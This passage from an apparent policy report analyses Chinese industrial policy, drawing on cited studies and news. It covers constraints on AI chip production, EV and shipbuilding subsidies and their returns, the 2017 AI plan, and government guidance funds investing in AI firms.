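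AI chips appear to be in severely short supply. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent and blamed a lack of components. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* in The Straits Times. That is equal to four-fifths of the number of AI chips Huawei sold in 2024.

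The main bottleneck is SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider it a more immediate constraint than chip design. MERICS reported that Huawei had access to as much as 70 percent of that capacity. Extra money for chip designers would worsen this crowding out, since more designers would compete for the same production lines.

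Goujon and colleagues estimate how many Ascend chips these lines could supply in 2027. Their pessimistic case, which assumes a quarter of the 7-nanometre capacity and a low yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work), gives about 1.2 million. With half the capacity and a yield of 50 percent, output could exceed 6 million. If the other assumptions are the same, the pessimistic case implies a yield of about 20 percent. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and has more capacity coming. TSMC's capacity for generations below 7 nanometres is already more than 11 times the entire 7-nanometre capacity of SMIC and Huawei.

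Each Chinese chip also does less work. In MERICS's 2025 assessment, the specifications of Huawei's 910B roughly matched those of Nvidia's much older A100, and the 910C was two 910B chips in one package. Huawei's chips crashed often, and programmers had to rewrite software they had written for Nvidia's. Huawei has since released new generations and promises to roughly double computing power with each one until 2029. It also plans to link up to 100,000 chips in one system, which would make up for weak chips but use more of them and more electricity.

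Chinese developers have mostly used domestic chips to run finished models and Nvidia's to train new ones, but this may be changing. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next main models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba says it is using its own chips for Qwen, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Washington's new licence rule for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese clients gives both firms another reason to switch.

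### The memory limit

To make more AI chips, China needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as processors. An AI chip must constantly fetch a model's parameters from memory, and it sits idle if they arrive too slowly. HBM consists of vertical stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and it delivers data much faster than ordinary memory. South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung together have about 85 percent of the HBM market, and the American firm Micron has the rest. The United States banned exports of HBM to China in December 2024. Goujon and colleagues expect a shortage of HBM to limit China's output of finished AI chips even if SMIC does very well.

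Tom's Hardware found in late 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT had sent samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, to several Chinese chip designers, but in tests they performed more like the previous generation. Its reported yield is 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK hynix, so it gets less than half as many usable stacks from the same number of attempts. CXMT plans to begin limited production by the end of 2026 and expand in 2027. Huawei says that it designs its own HBM and has sold a card with 112 gigabytes of it since March, but does not say who makes the memory. These figures rest largely on anonymous reports, so the true yield could be higher or lower.

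### Lithography and the attempt at EUV

The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC prints its 7-nanometre chips with older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose longer wavelength requires several exposures to draw the finest lines. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors, so Goujon and colleagues do not expect SMIC to move below 7 nanometres without a serious loss of yield.

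China cannot yet supply its own DUV machines in quantity either. In July 2026 it began producing immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines (Li, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, 2026). The target is five machines a year (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). Simpler dry machines are further along. Their maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, claims they have processed over 10 million wafers, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*, 2026).

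Beijing's EUV project has a prototype that has not yet made any chips, Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026. Jo (2026) was similarly cautious in October, in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that Langdao Silex, a start-up from Tsinghua University, has shown one essential part, a light source of just over 15 watts, and needs another three to five years to turn it into a commercial product. One of the start-up's investors has links to SMIC.

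ASML used light sources of about 10 watts in its first demonstration machines in 2007 and reached 250 watts in mass production only in 2018. Langdao appears to measure power where the light originates, while ASML measures what remains further along the light's path, so comparing Langdao's 15 watts with ASML's figures probably overstates Langdao's progress. A latecomer can learn from ASML's choices and may move faster, but it must still build the mirrors and the mechanism that positions the wafer. ASML needs more than 800 suppliers for a complete machine.

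### How long the money took

| Product | Starting point | Position in late 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre AI chips | Big Fund, 2014 | Huawei adapted a chip to SMIC's process in 2022 and sold 200,000 AI chips in 2024 | 8 years to a design, 10 to volume sales |
| Ordinary computer memory | Hefei's stake in CXMT, 2016 | Large profits in 2026 | 10 years |
| Immersion DUV machines | Big Fund, 2014 | First production in 2026 | 12 years |
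| High-bandwidth memory | Production line at the chipmaker XMC, 2024 | Samples at CXMT; no volume production anywhere in China | Over 2 years, unfinished |
| EUV light source | Founding of Langdao Silex, 2024 | Prototype | 5 to 7 years, if its forecast holds |

The starting points are rough, and several understate the lag because Chinese firms had already worked on these products by then. The 2014 fund also did not pay for everything in the table. Still, about a decade passed between the first large investment and a product that customers bought in volume.

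Copying a factory that already works is much quicker than learning a new process. YMTC registered the company for its third memory factory in September 2025 and expects the factory to produce about 50,000 wafers a month by 2027. A sharp increase in public spending could therefore raise China's output of chips it already makes within two or three years, if Chinese firms can get the machines. Judging by the record, progress in HBM and advanced lithography, where engineers still have to learn the process, would probably take five to ten years. Foreign firms will have more advanced technology by then, and TSMC and Samsung are already shifting to 2 nanometres.

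New controls also put past investments at risk. SMIC and CXMT depend on foreign companies to maintain and repair their machines, which would gradually fail without that work. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop the servicing of restricted equipment in Chinese factories.

The year 2026 gives early evidence of what happens once chips become profitable. First-half profits rose 99 percent at the listed Chinese chip companies that had reported by late August, according to the state planning agency in Global Times' *Chinese listed IC firms post 99% jump in H1 net profits*. But investment in chip manufacturing grew only 11.5 percent in the first seven months. Much of the new capital came from the stock market, where CXMT alone raised about twice what the first Big Fund had invested in an average year. State-linked investors still contributed,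 but on a smaller scale. China Life, the country's largest insurer, committed nearly 5 billion yuan to a chip fund. Chip companies pooled another 3.91 billion yuan in their own fund, according to Cao (2026), in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*. This fits the substitution explanation. But SMIC's co-chief executive expects a severe capacity shortage until at least mid-2028, so investment may also be growing slowly because Chinese firms cannot get enough machines, whoever pays for them.

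## China's electric-vehicle subsidies and what studies find about Chinese industrial policy

Beijing paid for chip factories partly because foreign governments could cut off China's supply of chips. Its car supply faced no such threat, so electric vehicles (EVs) are a clearer test of whether a state spends more once a technology becomes profitable. But EVs are also the best-known success of Chinese industrial policy, so they are a poor guide to how such policies usually turn out. Studies of shipyards and listed companies find less favorable results.

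### Which came first, the money or the market

China's support for electric vehicles (EVs) began with research. The 863 Programme was already funding work on EVs in the early 2000s, when hardly anyone in China could buy one. The government introduced rebates for buyers around 2010 and exempted EVs from the 10 percent sales tax on cars in 2014. Governments also bought EVs for their own use and paid for charging poles. Regulations made licence plates easier to get for an EV than for a petrol car, and a credit scheme pushed carmakers to raise the electric share of their output.

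Scott Kennedy's *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts China's financial support for electric vehicles at $230.9 billion from 2009 to 2023. The total covers rebates, tax exemption, charging infrastructure, research programmes and government purchases.

| Period | Support per year | With the official figure for the tax exemption |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2017 | About $6.7 billion on average | Not available |
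| 2018–2020 | Roughly three times as much | Not available |
| 2022 | $45.8 billion | $28.6 billion |
| 2023 | $45.3 billion | $22.9 billion |

Two-fifths of the fifteen-year total came in 2022 and 2023, when EVs were already selling by the million. But support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023, and support as a share of EV sales fell from over 40 percent in the early years to 11.4 percent. The state therefore gave the most per car when the market was least proven, and the total grew because people bought more cars. The cost of a rebate on every qualifying car and a tax break worth a tenth of its price rises automatically with sales.

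By 2023 the tax exemption made up $39.6 billion of Kennedy's total, so most of the late surge was revenue the treasury did not collect. The true figure may be much lower, since the tax authorities reported exemptions of only $17.2 billion that year. Kennedy kept his own method because the authorities have published only two years of data and have not explained their assumptions. Support held steady in 2023 on his figures but fell by a fifth on the official ones.

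Officials started the programme when there were no visible returns, betting on returns they expected. Mazzocco (2023), in testimony to a US congressional commission, stressed that the policies coincided with better batteries and greater acceptance by consumers, while many established carmakers dismissed the technology. Chinese firms saw a chance to overtake companies with decades of patents on conventional cars.

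Once the electric-vehicle industry had succeeded, the central government withdrew part of its support. It cut the buyers' rebate in 2022 and ended it in 2023, because of the cost and because it wanted fewer producers. This fits the substitution and ability-to-pay explanations better than the idea that success brings more government funding.

Grants to firms followed their success more closely. The battery maker CATL received $76.7 million in government subsidies in 2018 and $809.2 million in 2023, when it held 36.8 percent of the world market. Kennedy leaves such payments out of his total, along with local rebates, cheap land, cheap credit and local governments' shareholdings. Hefei, for example, put 5 billion yuan into the carmaker NIO in 2020 for 17 percent of its core business, and sold most of the stake in 2022. Kennedy thinks the omitted support could rival what he counted.

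Boullenois, Tian and Gormley (2024), in *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*, found the same preference for winners across listed companies. Grants to the 200 largest recipients kept rising fast up to 2023, while those to the other 2,941 companies grew much more slowly than before the pandemic. Local officials with tight budgets prefer low-risk recipients and protect large employers. If they treat AI the same way, visible profits would lead them to give more public money, mainly to the firms that need it least.

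### How subsidies produced overcapacity

Beijing signals to every province at once which industry to back, and each province wants its own factory. Boullenois and colleagues explain that in the solar industry, a local government usually signs a contract requiring the company to reach a set capacity or output by a set date or repay the subsidy. The company then builds whether or not it has customers. In 2023 Chinese firms added 861 gigawatts of solar panel capacity, more than twice what the world installed that year. By February 2024 the average Chinese panel maker was using 23 percent of its capacity.

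Battery makers also had excess capacity. In 2023 they produced less than 40 percent of the cells they could have made, according to International Energy Agency figures that CSIS cites.

Idle factories lead to price wars because a firm that has already paid for its plant gains from any sale that more than covers materials, labour and power, even if the price never repays the investment. Normally, weak firms would close and prices would recover. In China, local governments often keep weak firms going, and banks would rather roll over a loan than write it off and report a loss. Carmakers also believe they can outlast their rivals, so few volunteer to merge or leave.

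About 500 EV ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, according to Wang, and roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to shrink and competition intensified in 2020. Kennedy counted 200 producers in 2024, so the two counts cannot cover the same firms. He also found that very few Chinese EV and battery makers made a profit.

The surviving carmakers had learned to build cheaply, and they looked for buyers abroad. In 2025 BYD overtook Tesla as the world's largest seller of battery-electric cars, selling about 38 percent more. Foreign governments had already reacted in 2024, when the United States imposed a 100 percent tariff on Chinese EVs and the European Union announced provisional duties of 17.4 to 38.1 percent. Kennedy doubts that Beijing planned to flood the world with cars, and blames a system that spreads support too widely and for too long.

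### What battery makers learned by making batteries

Chinese EVs are cheap partly because the cost of making them fell, not only because of desperate pricing. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of that fall came from learning by doing, the savings a firm gains from experience making a product. A battery plant has hundreds of settings to tune, and tiny impurities can ruin a batch, so experienced engineers waste less.

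The economists used sales of EV models from 2013 to 2020 in 13 countries, which made up about 95 percent of the world market. Battery costs are trade secrets, so they estimated them from car prices, using a model of the profit that carmakers and battery suppliers add. They also had to separate the effect of experience on costs from the reverse effect, since a firm with low costs sells more and so gains more experience. To do this, they used differences in subsidies between countries and years. A supplier whose batteries went into cars sold in countries with generous subsidies gained experience for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency. The economists compared such suppliers with those selling in less generous markets and attributed the extra fall in costs to experience.

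Each doubling of a battery supplier's total past output cut its costs by 9.2 percent. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in total output would reduce costs to about 38 percent of their starting level. Experience accounted for 42 percent of the fall in battery costs over the period, and technical progress across the industry for another 34 percent, according to *It’s Not Just Subsidies*, a summary of the study by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Barwick and colleagues had earlier estimated the saving at 7.5 percent per doubling, so the exact rate depends on modelling choices.

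Subsidies increase EV sales more when battery suppliers learn from experience, because each extra sale makes later batteries cheaper. In the model, buyers in the 13 countries purchase about 3 million EVs in total with neither subsidies nor learning. Subsidies alone add 0.83 million, while the same subsidies with learning add about 3.2 million. Suppliers have too little reason to invest in this learning themselves. CATL, for example, keeps only about 22 percent of the total gain from its own additional experience, and the rest goes to carmakers, drivers and others.

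China also steered production experience towards its own battery makers. From January 2016 to June 2019 it paid purchase subsidies only for vehicles with batteries from approved domestic producers. The share of EV sales in China that used Chinese batteries rose from below 70 percent to nearly 90 percent. Chinese buyers paid higher prices, and carmakers lost at first because Japanese and Korean batteries were then cheaper to make. But CATL and BYD gained experience faster than their foreign rivals, and by 2020 Chinese batteries were in 11 percent of the EV models sold outside China, up from almost none in 2016. Other economies lost an estimated $7.64 billion.

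The policy worked because it came early. A young firm can double its total output quickly, while a large one may need years. Barwick and colleagues estimate that if Beijing had introduced the policy five years later, Chinese consumers would have lost more than battery makers gained.

Support for EVs also encouraged innovation. *Industrial Policies and Innovation* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found that a 10 percent increase in the incentives a carmaker or battery firm received led to about 4 percent more EV innovation.

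### Shipbuilding, where the money bought market share

China built less than a tenth of the world's ships around 2000. Its Five-Year Plan for 2006 to 2010 made shipbuilding a strategic industry, and within a few years China was the largest producer. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) studied what the policy had cost in *Industrial Policy Implementation*. Officials published little about the subsidies, so the economists inferred their size from the apparent fall in Chinese shipyards' costs after 2006, using foreign yards for comparison where they could. They then simulated the world industry with and without the subsidies.

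China's shipbuilders received an estimated 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) in subsidies from 2006 to 2013, almost half the industry's revenue in those years. The subsidies raised China's share of the world market by 42 percent. Only 30 percent of the extra Chinese production added to world output, and the rest replaced ships that South Korea and Japan would have built. About 143 Chinese firms entered the industry, compared with 64 in the simulation without support. Ship prices fell, and capacity use at Chinese yards would have been about 19 percent higher during the 2009 to 2013 slump without the subsidies.

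The simulations also compare ways of spending the money. The next table gives the long-run profit Chinese shipyards gained for every 100 yuan of subsidy. A figure below 100 means the subsidy cost more than the industry gained.

| Policy simulated | Profit gained per 100 yuan |
|---|---|
| All subsidies together, as China paid them | 18 |
| Entry subsidies only, such as cheap land for new yards | 32 |
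| Production subsidies only | 50 |
| Investment subsidies only | 74 |
| Production and investment subsidies during the 2006–2008 boom | 38 |
| The same during the 2009–2013 slump | 70 |
| The same after 2013, for every firm | 37 |
| The same after 2013, for the 56 most profitable firms | 71 |

Entry subsidies did worst because they attracted small, high-cost shipyards that would otherwise have stayed out of the industry. New yards were idle more often than older ones, and the number of active Chinese shipyards fell by almost half between 2009 and 2020.

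Timing mattered nearly as much as the type of subsidy. During a boom, shipyards already run near full capacity, so subsidies pay for expensive expansion and keep weak firms alive. China nonetheless gave out 90 percent of its shipbuilding subsidies during the 2006 to 2008 boom. A government that waited for AI to become profitable and then spent heavily would repeat this mistake, because chips, power and engineers are scarcest when demand is high.

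Choosing the right firms could almost double the return, but officials chose badly. From 2013 the government published a list of approved shipyards. Of the 56 listed shipyards in the study's data, only 31 were among the 56 most profitable, and the list favoured state-owned firms.

Other parts of the economy also gained, because more ships made freight cheaper. By a rough calculation, the subsidies raised China's trade by 5 percent, or $144 billion a year. Only a fraction of that trade is additional income, so the $144 billion can't be compared directly with the cost of the subsidies. The return of 18 also depends on subsidies that nobody observed directly. If they were smaller than the model implies, the policy wasted less.

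### Cash grants and the firms that get them

Beyond shipbuilding, *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) covered almost the full range of non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2007 to 2018. Listed companies have had to disclose the cash subsidies they receive since 2007, and the total rose from $4 billion to $29 billion over the period.

The economists first estimated each firm's productivity, meaning how much it sold given its workers, assets and purchased inputs, compared with other firms in its industry. To see which firms got subsidies, they related a firm's subsidies to its productivity the year before. To see what the subsidies did, they related its productivity to the subsidies it had received over three years. In both cases they compared each firm with itself at other times and removed changes that affected all firms in a given year, so a company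 that was always efficient, or a nationwide recession, would not distort the result.

Subsidies tended to go to larger, more profitable firms with lower productivity, and productivity fell slightly after firms received them. Subsidies whose stated purpose was research and innovation, or better equipment, had no statistically significant effect on productivity. Employment rose in the year of the payment and dropped back the next, perhaps because some firms hired temporarily to qualify. Managers and consultants described brokers who find suitable schemes for firms and take a percentage. Some firms collect the money without changing their plans.

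These are correlations, as Branstetter and colleagues acknowledge. A city may help a firm because the firm is already in trouble, in which case the trouble explains the poor productivity that follows. The data also leave out cheap loans, land and tax breaks. They cover only firms listed in China, so they cannot show whether a whole industry was gaining on foreign rivals.

Other researchers have found mixed results for innovation. *Picking 'winners' in China* (Howell, 2017) compared subsidised firms with similar unsubsidised ones and found that subsidies hurt economic performance but promoted innovation in higher-technology industries. A 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, which Branstetter and colleagues review, examined a tax cut for firms whose research spending passed a threshold. It found that much of the reported research spending was ordinary expenses that firms had relabelled. A sharp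 increase in AI funding would give companies the same reason to call ordinary software AI.

### Waste and success in the same industry

Critics of Chinese industrial policy point to unprofitable firms, idle plants and grants to the wrong companies, while its defenders point to BYD and CATL. Both usually have their facts right because they are measuring different things. An investor wants the money back, but a government that wants a domestic industry may care only whether the industry exists and sells. Shipbuilding subsidies raised China's market share by 42 percent but returned 18 yuan for every 100 spent. Wang similarly considers Chinese technology funding in general inefficient at earning returns but remarkably effective at industrialising a technology.

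An industry can also benefit from firms that fail. The competition that ruined hundreds of carmakers forced the rest to cut costs, and the suppliers that had emerged to serve all of them remained. Xing, Liu and Zhang argue that EVs needed both policy and market competition to succeed. This weakens the case against supporting many firms at first, but it does not justify continuing to support failing ones, and the shipbuilding results are strong evidence against doing so.

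Whether the waste was worth it depends on how much manufacturers learned from subsidised production. Batteries became cheaper with every doubling of output, so early subsidies had lasting effects. In shipbuilding, where much of China's output was of mature designs, Barwick and colleagues found no evidence that learning spread across the industry, and the subsidies mostly moved orders from one country to another. There is still no full cost-benefit analysis of the EV subsidies that includes the local funding Kennedy left out. Even a favourable result would have to be weighed against the other industries that China subsidised with less success.

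### How far the comparison with AI goes

Chinese AI already resembles the early EV industry. Wang counted at least 130 large language models in China by mid-2023, about 40 percent of the world's total. Their developers then cut access prices by more than 90 percent. Many data centres stood idle or ran at 20 to 30 percent of capacity. Developers looked for customers abroad, and in March 2026 Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These exports are harder to stop than car exports because tariffs don't apply to free downloads.

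The comparison is weaker on supply. A Chinese carmaker that won more customers could order more batteries, and Chinese suppliers could build another plant. AI developers cannot get more advanced chips this way. Computing vouchers, like the EV rebate, cost more as use rises. But while chips are scarce, larger vouchers add no capacity, so the cycle in which sales lead to experience and lower costs stalls.

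That cycle could still work for the chips themselves. Battery making and chipmaking both improve as engineers tune a complicated process and scrap less of the output. When Chinese officials press companies to buy Huawei's chips, they are doing roughly what the battery rule did from 2016, which was to have domestic buyers accept a worse product for a while so that domestic producers could learn. But the battery rule succeeded while Chinese firms could expand quickly and the gap with foreign rivals was closing. SMIC is short of machines, and its foreign rivals keep moving ahead.

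American AI companies are also unlike the carmakers that dismissed EVs. Electric motors made decades of experience with engines less valuable, so a newcomer such as the phone maker Xiaomi could build a respectable car. Chinese AI developers have had no comparable shortcut and are competing on the same technology as the American leaders. A cheaper car that is nearly as good will sell, and so will a cheaper AI model. EVs are therefore an encouraging precedent for spreading AI through the economy, but a much weaker one for building the world's best model.

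Surplus capacity also loses its value faster in AI than in car-making. NIO first had its cars built at another carmaker's plant, which it later took over. Another company can likewise reuse a data centre's building and power supply, but the chips fall behind with each new generation. A car factory can still be useful after sitting idle for several years, but chips bought in a subsidy rush would by then be several generations old.

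## China's 2017 AI plan and its government venture funds

Beijing had funded electric vehicles for more than a decade before it began to treat AI as a separate industry. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals for three dates.

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
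| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The amounts, from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), are targets for the size of the industry, not for public spending. To meet them, the core industry would have to grow by about 20 percent a year after 2020. In the chapter on resources, the State Council gave no budget and told officials to make full use of existing funds and laboratories and to let the market lead. It announced one new research megaproject, for basic theory and shared technology, and linked it to programmes already running.

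In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), two of the plan's translators, Elsa Kania and Rogier Creemers, expected the government to put considerable money behind it. Creemers nevertheless called the plan "not a moonshot" because it lacked the single clear objective of the Apollo program. He considered it closer to a wish list, with some passages included only to placate rival ministries. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster traced the plan to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and wanted a new cause.

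### AlphaGo and the plans that came before it

AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. The State Council completed its plan on 8 July 2017, about six weeks after the second match, which is very little time to draft a programme covering courts, hospitals, cities and the army and get a large bureaucracy to agree to it.

In May 2016 the government had already issued a three-year AI plan to carry out "Internet Plus" (translated by CSET as *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). Internet Plus was a State Council policy from 2015, before both Go matches. The opening chapter of the 2017 plan points to developed countries that were drawing up AI strategies to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and it does not mention Go.

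AlphaGo may have mattered more to China's top leaders. They began paying close attention to AI in 2017, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington. AlphaGo's matches could explain why the State Council issued the plan under its own name after ministries had been preparing it, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

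The drafters also hoped AI would become a "new engine of economic development" as China's growth slowed. They were relying on forecasts. The consultancy PwC predicted that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, as Fortune (2018) reported. It expected China to gain more than any other country because manufacturing makes up so much of its output, according to Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017). Chinese companies already earned money from speech and face recognition, but AI had not yet visibly affected national growth. The plan is therefore evidence of how China responds to a promising forecast and a foreign lead, but not of how it would respond to growth that AI had already produced.

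### What the government spent on AI research

China's Finance Ministry does not report spending on AI research separately. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET study, estimated it for 2018 by multiplying the ministry's total for each kind of research by the share that seemed to go to AI. For basic research, they searched the descriptions of grants from China's main science foundation and estimated a share of 1 to 3 percent. For applied research and development, they read 40 funding calls covering 594 projects. Projects that explicitly mentioned AI, intelligent systems or AI methods accounted for 3 percent of the money. Counting all "smart", autonomous or robotic projects raised the share to 13 percent, which they lowered to 10 because much of that money probably paid for hardware.

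This method gave an estimate of $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion for civilian AI research. Military research added $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion, assuming the army gave AI about the same share as civilian agencies did. The total was $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold had very little confidence in the exact figures, but they were fairly sure that China was not spending tens of billions a year, as some Americans believed. That belief came partly from a US Air Force general's estimate that China's spending on AI systems would reach $70 billion by 2020, which many commentators took for public research money. The US government planned to spend about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, so the two governments were probably spending similar amounts.

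Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, found only $138 million of civilian spending in 2018 that they could compare with American federal figures. They counted individual projects in three central programmes and used the US budget's definition of AI, which leaves out work that belongs mainly to other fields, such as robotics. Their figure is a minimum because they did not extrapolate to the rest of the government. They argued against doing so because the two programmes with usable data covered only about 10 percent of the government's civilian research.

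Both estimates cover a single year, so they cannot show whether the plan caused a sharp increase. The Finance Ministry's total for all research rose by about 10 percent between 2017 and 2018, but AI was such a small part of it that AI funding could have grown much faster without anyone outside the government noticing.

The state also bought AI. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimates these purchases at $5.6 billion a year, as much as Acharya and Arnold's high estimate for all civilian AI research. Three of the four economists had earlier found that government contracts for facial recognition encouraged innovation.

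### The start-up boom of 2017

Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, when American start-ups received 38 percent. The world total rose by 141 percent in 2017 to $15.2 billion, according to figures from the data company CB Insights in *Nation takes big strides in funding AI firms* (Ouyang, 2018). By these figures, funding for Chinese AI start-ups grew about tenfold, from $0.7 billion to $7.3 billion.

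The figures include private and foreign money, so they do not show a tenfold rise in public spending. Peng (2018) reported in *Chinese Startups Hauled In Half of 2017 Global AI Funding* that American investors took part in 20 deals with Chinese AI start-ups in 2017, twice as many as the year before. More than half of the year had also passed before the State Council published its plan.

China's lead came from a few very large deals. The market research firm ABI Research, whose totals are lower than those of CB Insights, counted 19 investments worth $4.9 billion in China and 155 worth $4.4 billion in the United States, according to ATM Marketplace's *China edges out US in AI investment* (2018). The average Chinese deal was therefore worth about $260 million, nine times the American average, and losing a couple of deals could have cost China the lead. The lead lasted one year, and in 2018 American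 start-ups raised $9.7 billion, 52.3 percent of the world total, according to ABI Research's *China's AI Ambition Gets A Reality Check*.

Much of the money went to facial recognition companies. SenseTime had raised $1.6 billion and its competitor Face++ $608 million, according to the South China Morning Post's *China is home to more than half of world's top AI unicorns*. ByteDance, whose main products were news and video apps, also appeared on CB Insights' list of AI start-ups, with $3.1 billion.

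### Funds that were already there

Public money reached start-ups mainly through guidance funds. Singer and Sheehan conclude that the plan redirected this existing system of funds towards AI. Local governments set up an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018. Beraja and colleagues give three reasons: central policy favoured the funds, the rules on them were looser than those on other public spending, and local officials competed to have one. From 2019 the average fell to 115 a year, as the economy slowed and Beijing tightened the rules. The boom in funds therefore began four years before the AI plan and ended within two years of it, and its causes had little to do with AI.

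Beraja and colleagues found that government funds put 73 percent of the money they invested into intermediate funds, many of which invested in further funds, so the money is hard to trace. They used company registration records, which list every firm's shareholders, to follow it through up to four layers, and linked more than 90 percent of it to specific operating companies. The data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies from 2000 to 2023.

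Beraja and colleagues put the total at $912 billion, but they describe it inconsistently, in one place as money invested in the decade to mid-2023 and in another as the funds' total capital. Wang estimates that $895 billion had been committed to guidance funds by the end of 2024, excluding infrastructure funds. The two numbers are so close that the $912 billion probably measures commitments too, at least in part. If so, it overstates what firms received, and Beraja and colleagues' finding that it is similar in size to annual American spending on industrial policy makes China's spending look larger than it was.

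The funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms, 23 percent of the money that could be traced. The economists identified AI firms by searching registered business descriptions for words such as "machine learning", "big data", "robotics" and "automation". Some 1.4 million companies qualified, many of which an engineer would not call AI firms. This broad definition is one reason the total is so much larger than Acharya and Arnold's estimate that guidance funds put at most $2 billion to $8 billion into AI in 2018. Another is that the funds' AI investment kept growing, as it had steadily since 2015, two years before the plan.

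Private venture funds put 21 percent of their money into AI, almost the same share as government funds did. This similarity by sector is not what one would expect if the state were mainly paying for what private investors neglect. The two kinds of fund differed in where the firms they backed were located and how much those firms had already achieved.

### Which firms they chose, and how those firms grew

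Private venture funds cluster in the rich coastal regions, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Since China restricts where people can settle, a talented founder in an inland province may never meet a private investor in Shanghai or Shenzhen. Government funds are spread more evenly, and poorer provinces have more of them than their share of AI firms would suggest. Local government funds also supplied a larger part of the state money that AI firms received in poorer provinces than in richer ones.

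Beraja and colleagues measured firms' output by the number of software products they had made. The table shows how firms with each kind of backing differed from AI firms that had no venture investors. The last two rows adjust for the firm's age and earlier output.

| Measure | Government-backed firms | Privately backed firms |
|---|---|---|
| Software products before the investment | 1.1 more | 3.1 more |
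| Software products by the end of 2023 | 6.3 more | 14.4 more |
| Growth in software output | 507 percentage points higher | 380 percentage points higher |

Government funds chose firms with weaker records, and those firms then grew faster in percentage terms. But high percentage growth is easier from a low base. A firm that goes from one product to six grows by 500 percent, while one that goes from three to fifteen grows by 400 percent but adds more than twice as many products. Firms with private backers still made far more software by 2023.

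Beraja and colleagues argue that this growth conflicts with the view that corruption or bureaucratic bias decides where the money goes. The evidence counts against the crudest version of that view, and it fits poorly with Acharya and Arnold's account, in which fund managers prefer safe investments in established companies. It doesn't prove that the money caused the growth, because fund managers may have picked firms that were about to grow anyway. Counting software products also gives a trivial program the same weight as an important one.

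Local knowledge seems to have helped. Firms with investors from their home region made about as much software before the investment as firms with outside investors, but more afterwards. By 2023 the gap was about two products among firms backed by government funds, which averaged around 20, and about five among firms backed by private funds, which averaged around 24.

### Why private investors followed

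Private investors also backed 4,115 of the 9,623 firms, and in about 71 percent of these cases the government had invested first. To find out which government investments drew in private money, the economists compared firms that a government fund had invested in directly with firms that had received state money only through an intermediate fund from another region. A direct investment by a local government fund raised the chance of later private investment by 21 percentage points, and one by a fund from elsewhere raised it by 17 points. Of the firms in this comparison, 53 percent attracted private investors.

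Private investors seem to have responded to officials' choice of a firm, not only to the cash it received. The effect of a local fund's choice was larger for firms with little software to show (23 points) than for stronger ones (14 points), as one would expect if investors used the government's choice as a substitute for a track record. They may have inferred that the firm was good, or that it had friends in government who would send it contracts. Beraja and colleagues cannot separate these two explanations and do not rule out corruption.

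This is some of the best evidence that Chinese public money increases private investment in AI, but it has two weaknesses. First, the private investors who moved towards particular firms may have taken the money from other firms. Second, some private funds were spending state money. According to Wang, state sources supplied 82 percent of new capital for Chinese venture funds by 2024, though the share was probably much lower when most of these investments took place.

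### Patient at the top, impatient below

Guidance funds are meant to supply patient capital, and the national ones nominally have 15 to 20 years to earn it back. Wang, who interviewed Chinese investors and start-up employees, found that by the time the money reaches a company, the company's investors often want results within three to five years.

National managers rarely pick companies themselves. They pass money to regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds that private managers usually run, and the managers at each layer add their own demands. Local officials change posts every three to five years and need results before their next promotion, so they have less reason to fund a research laboratory that might take nine years to succeed, when a successor would get the credit.

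Many local governments also set a reinvestment condition, which requires companies that accept their money to invest in the area. A start-up may then have to open a local office or factory even if hiring researchers elsewhere would help it more.

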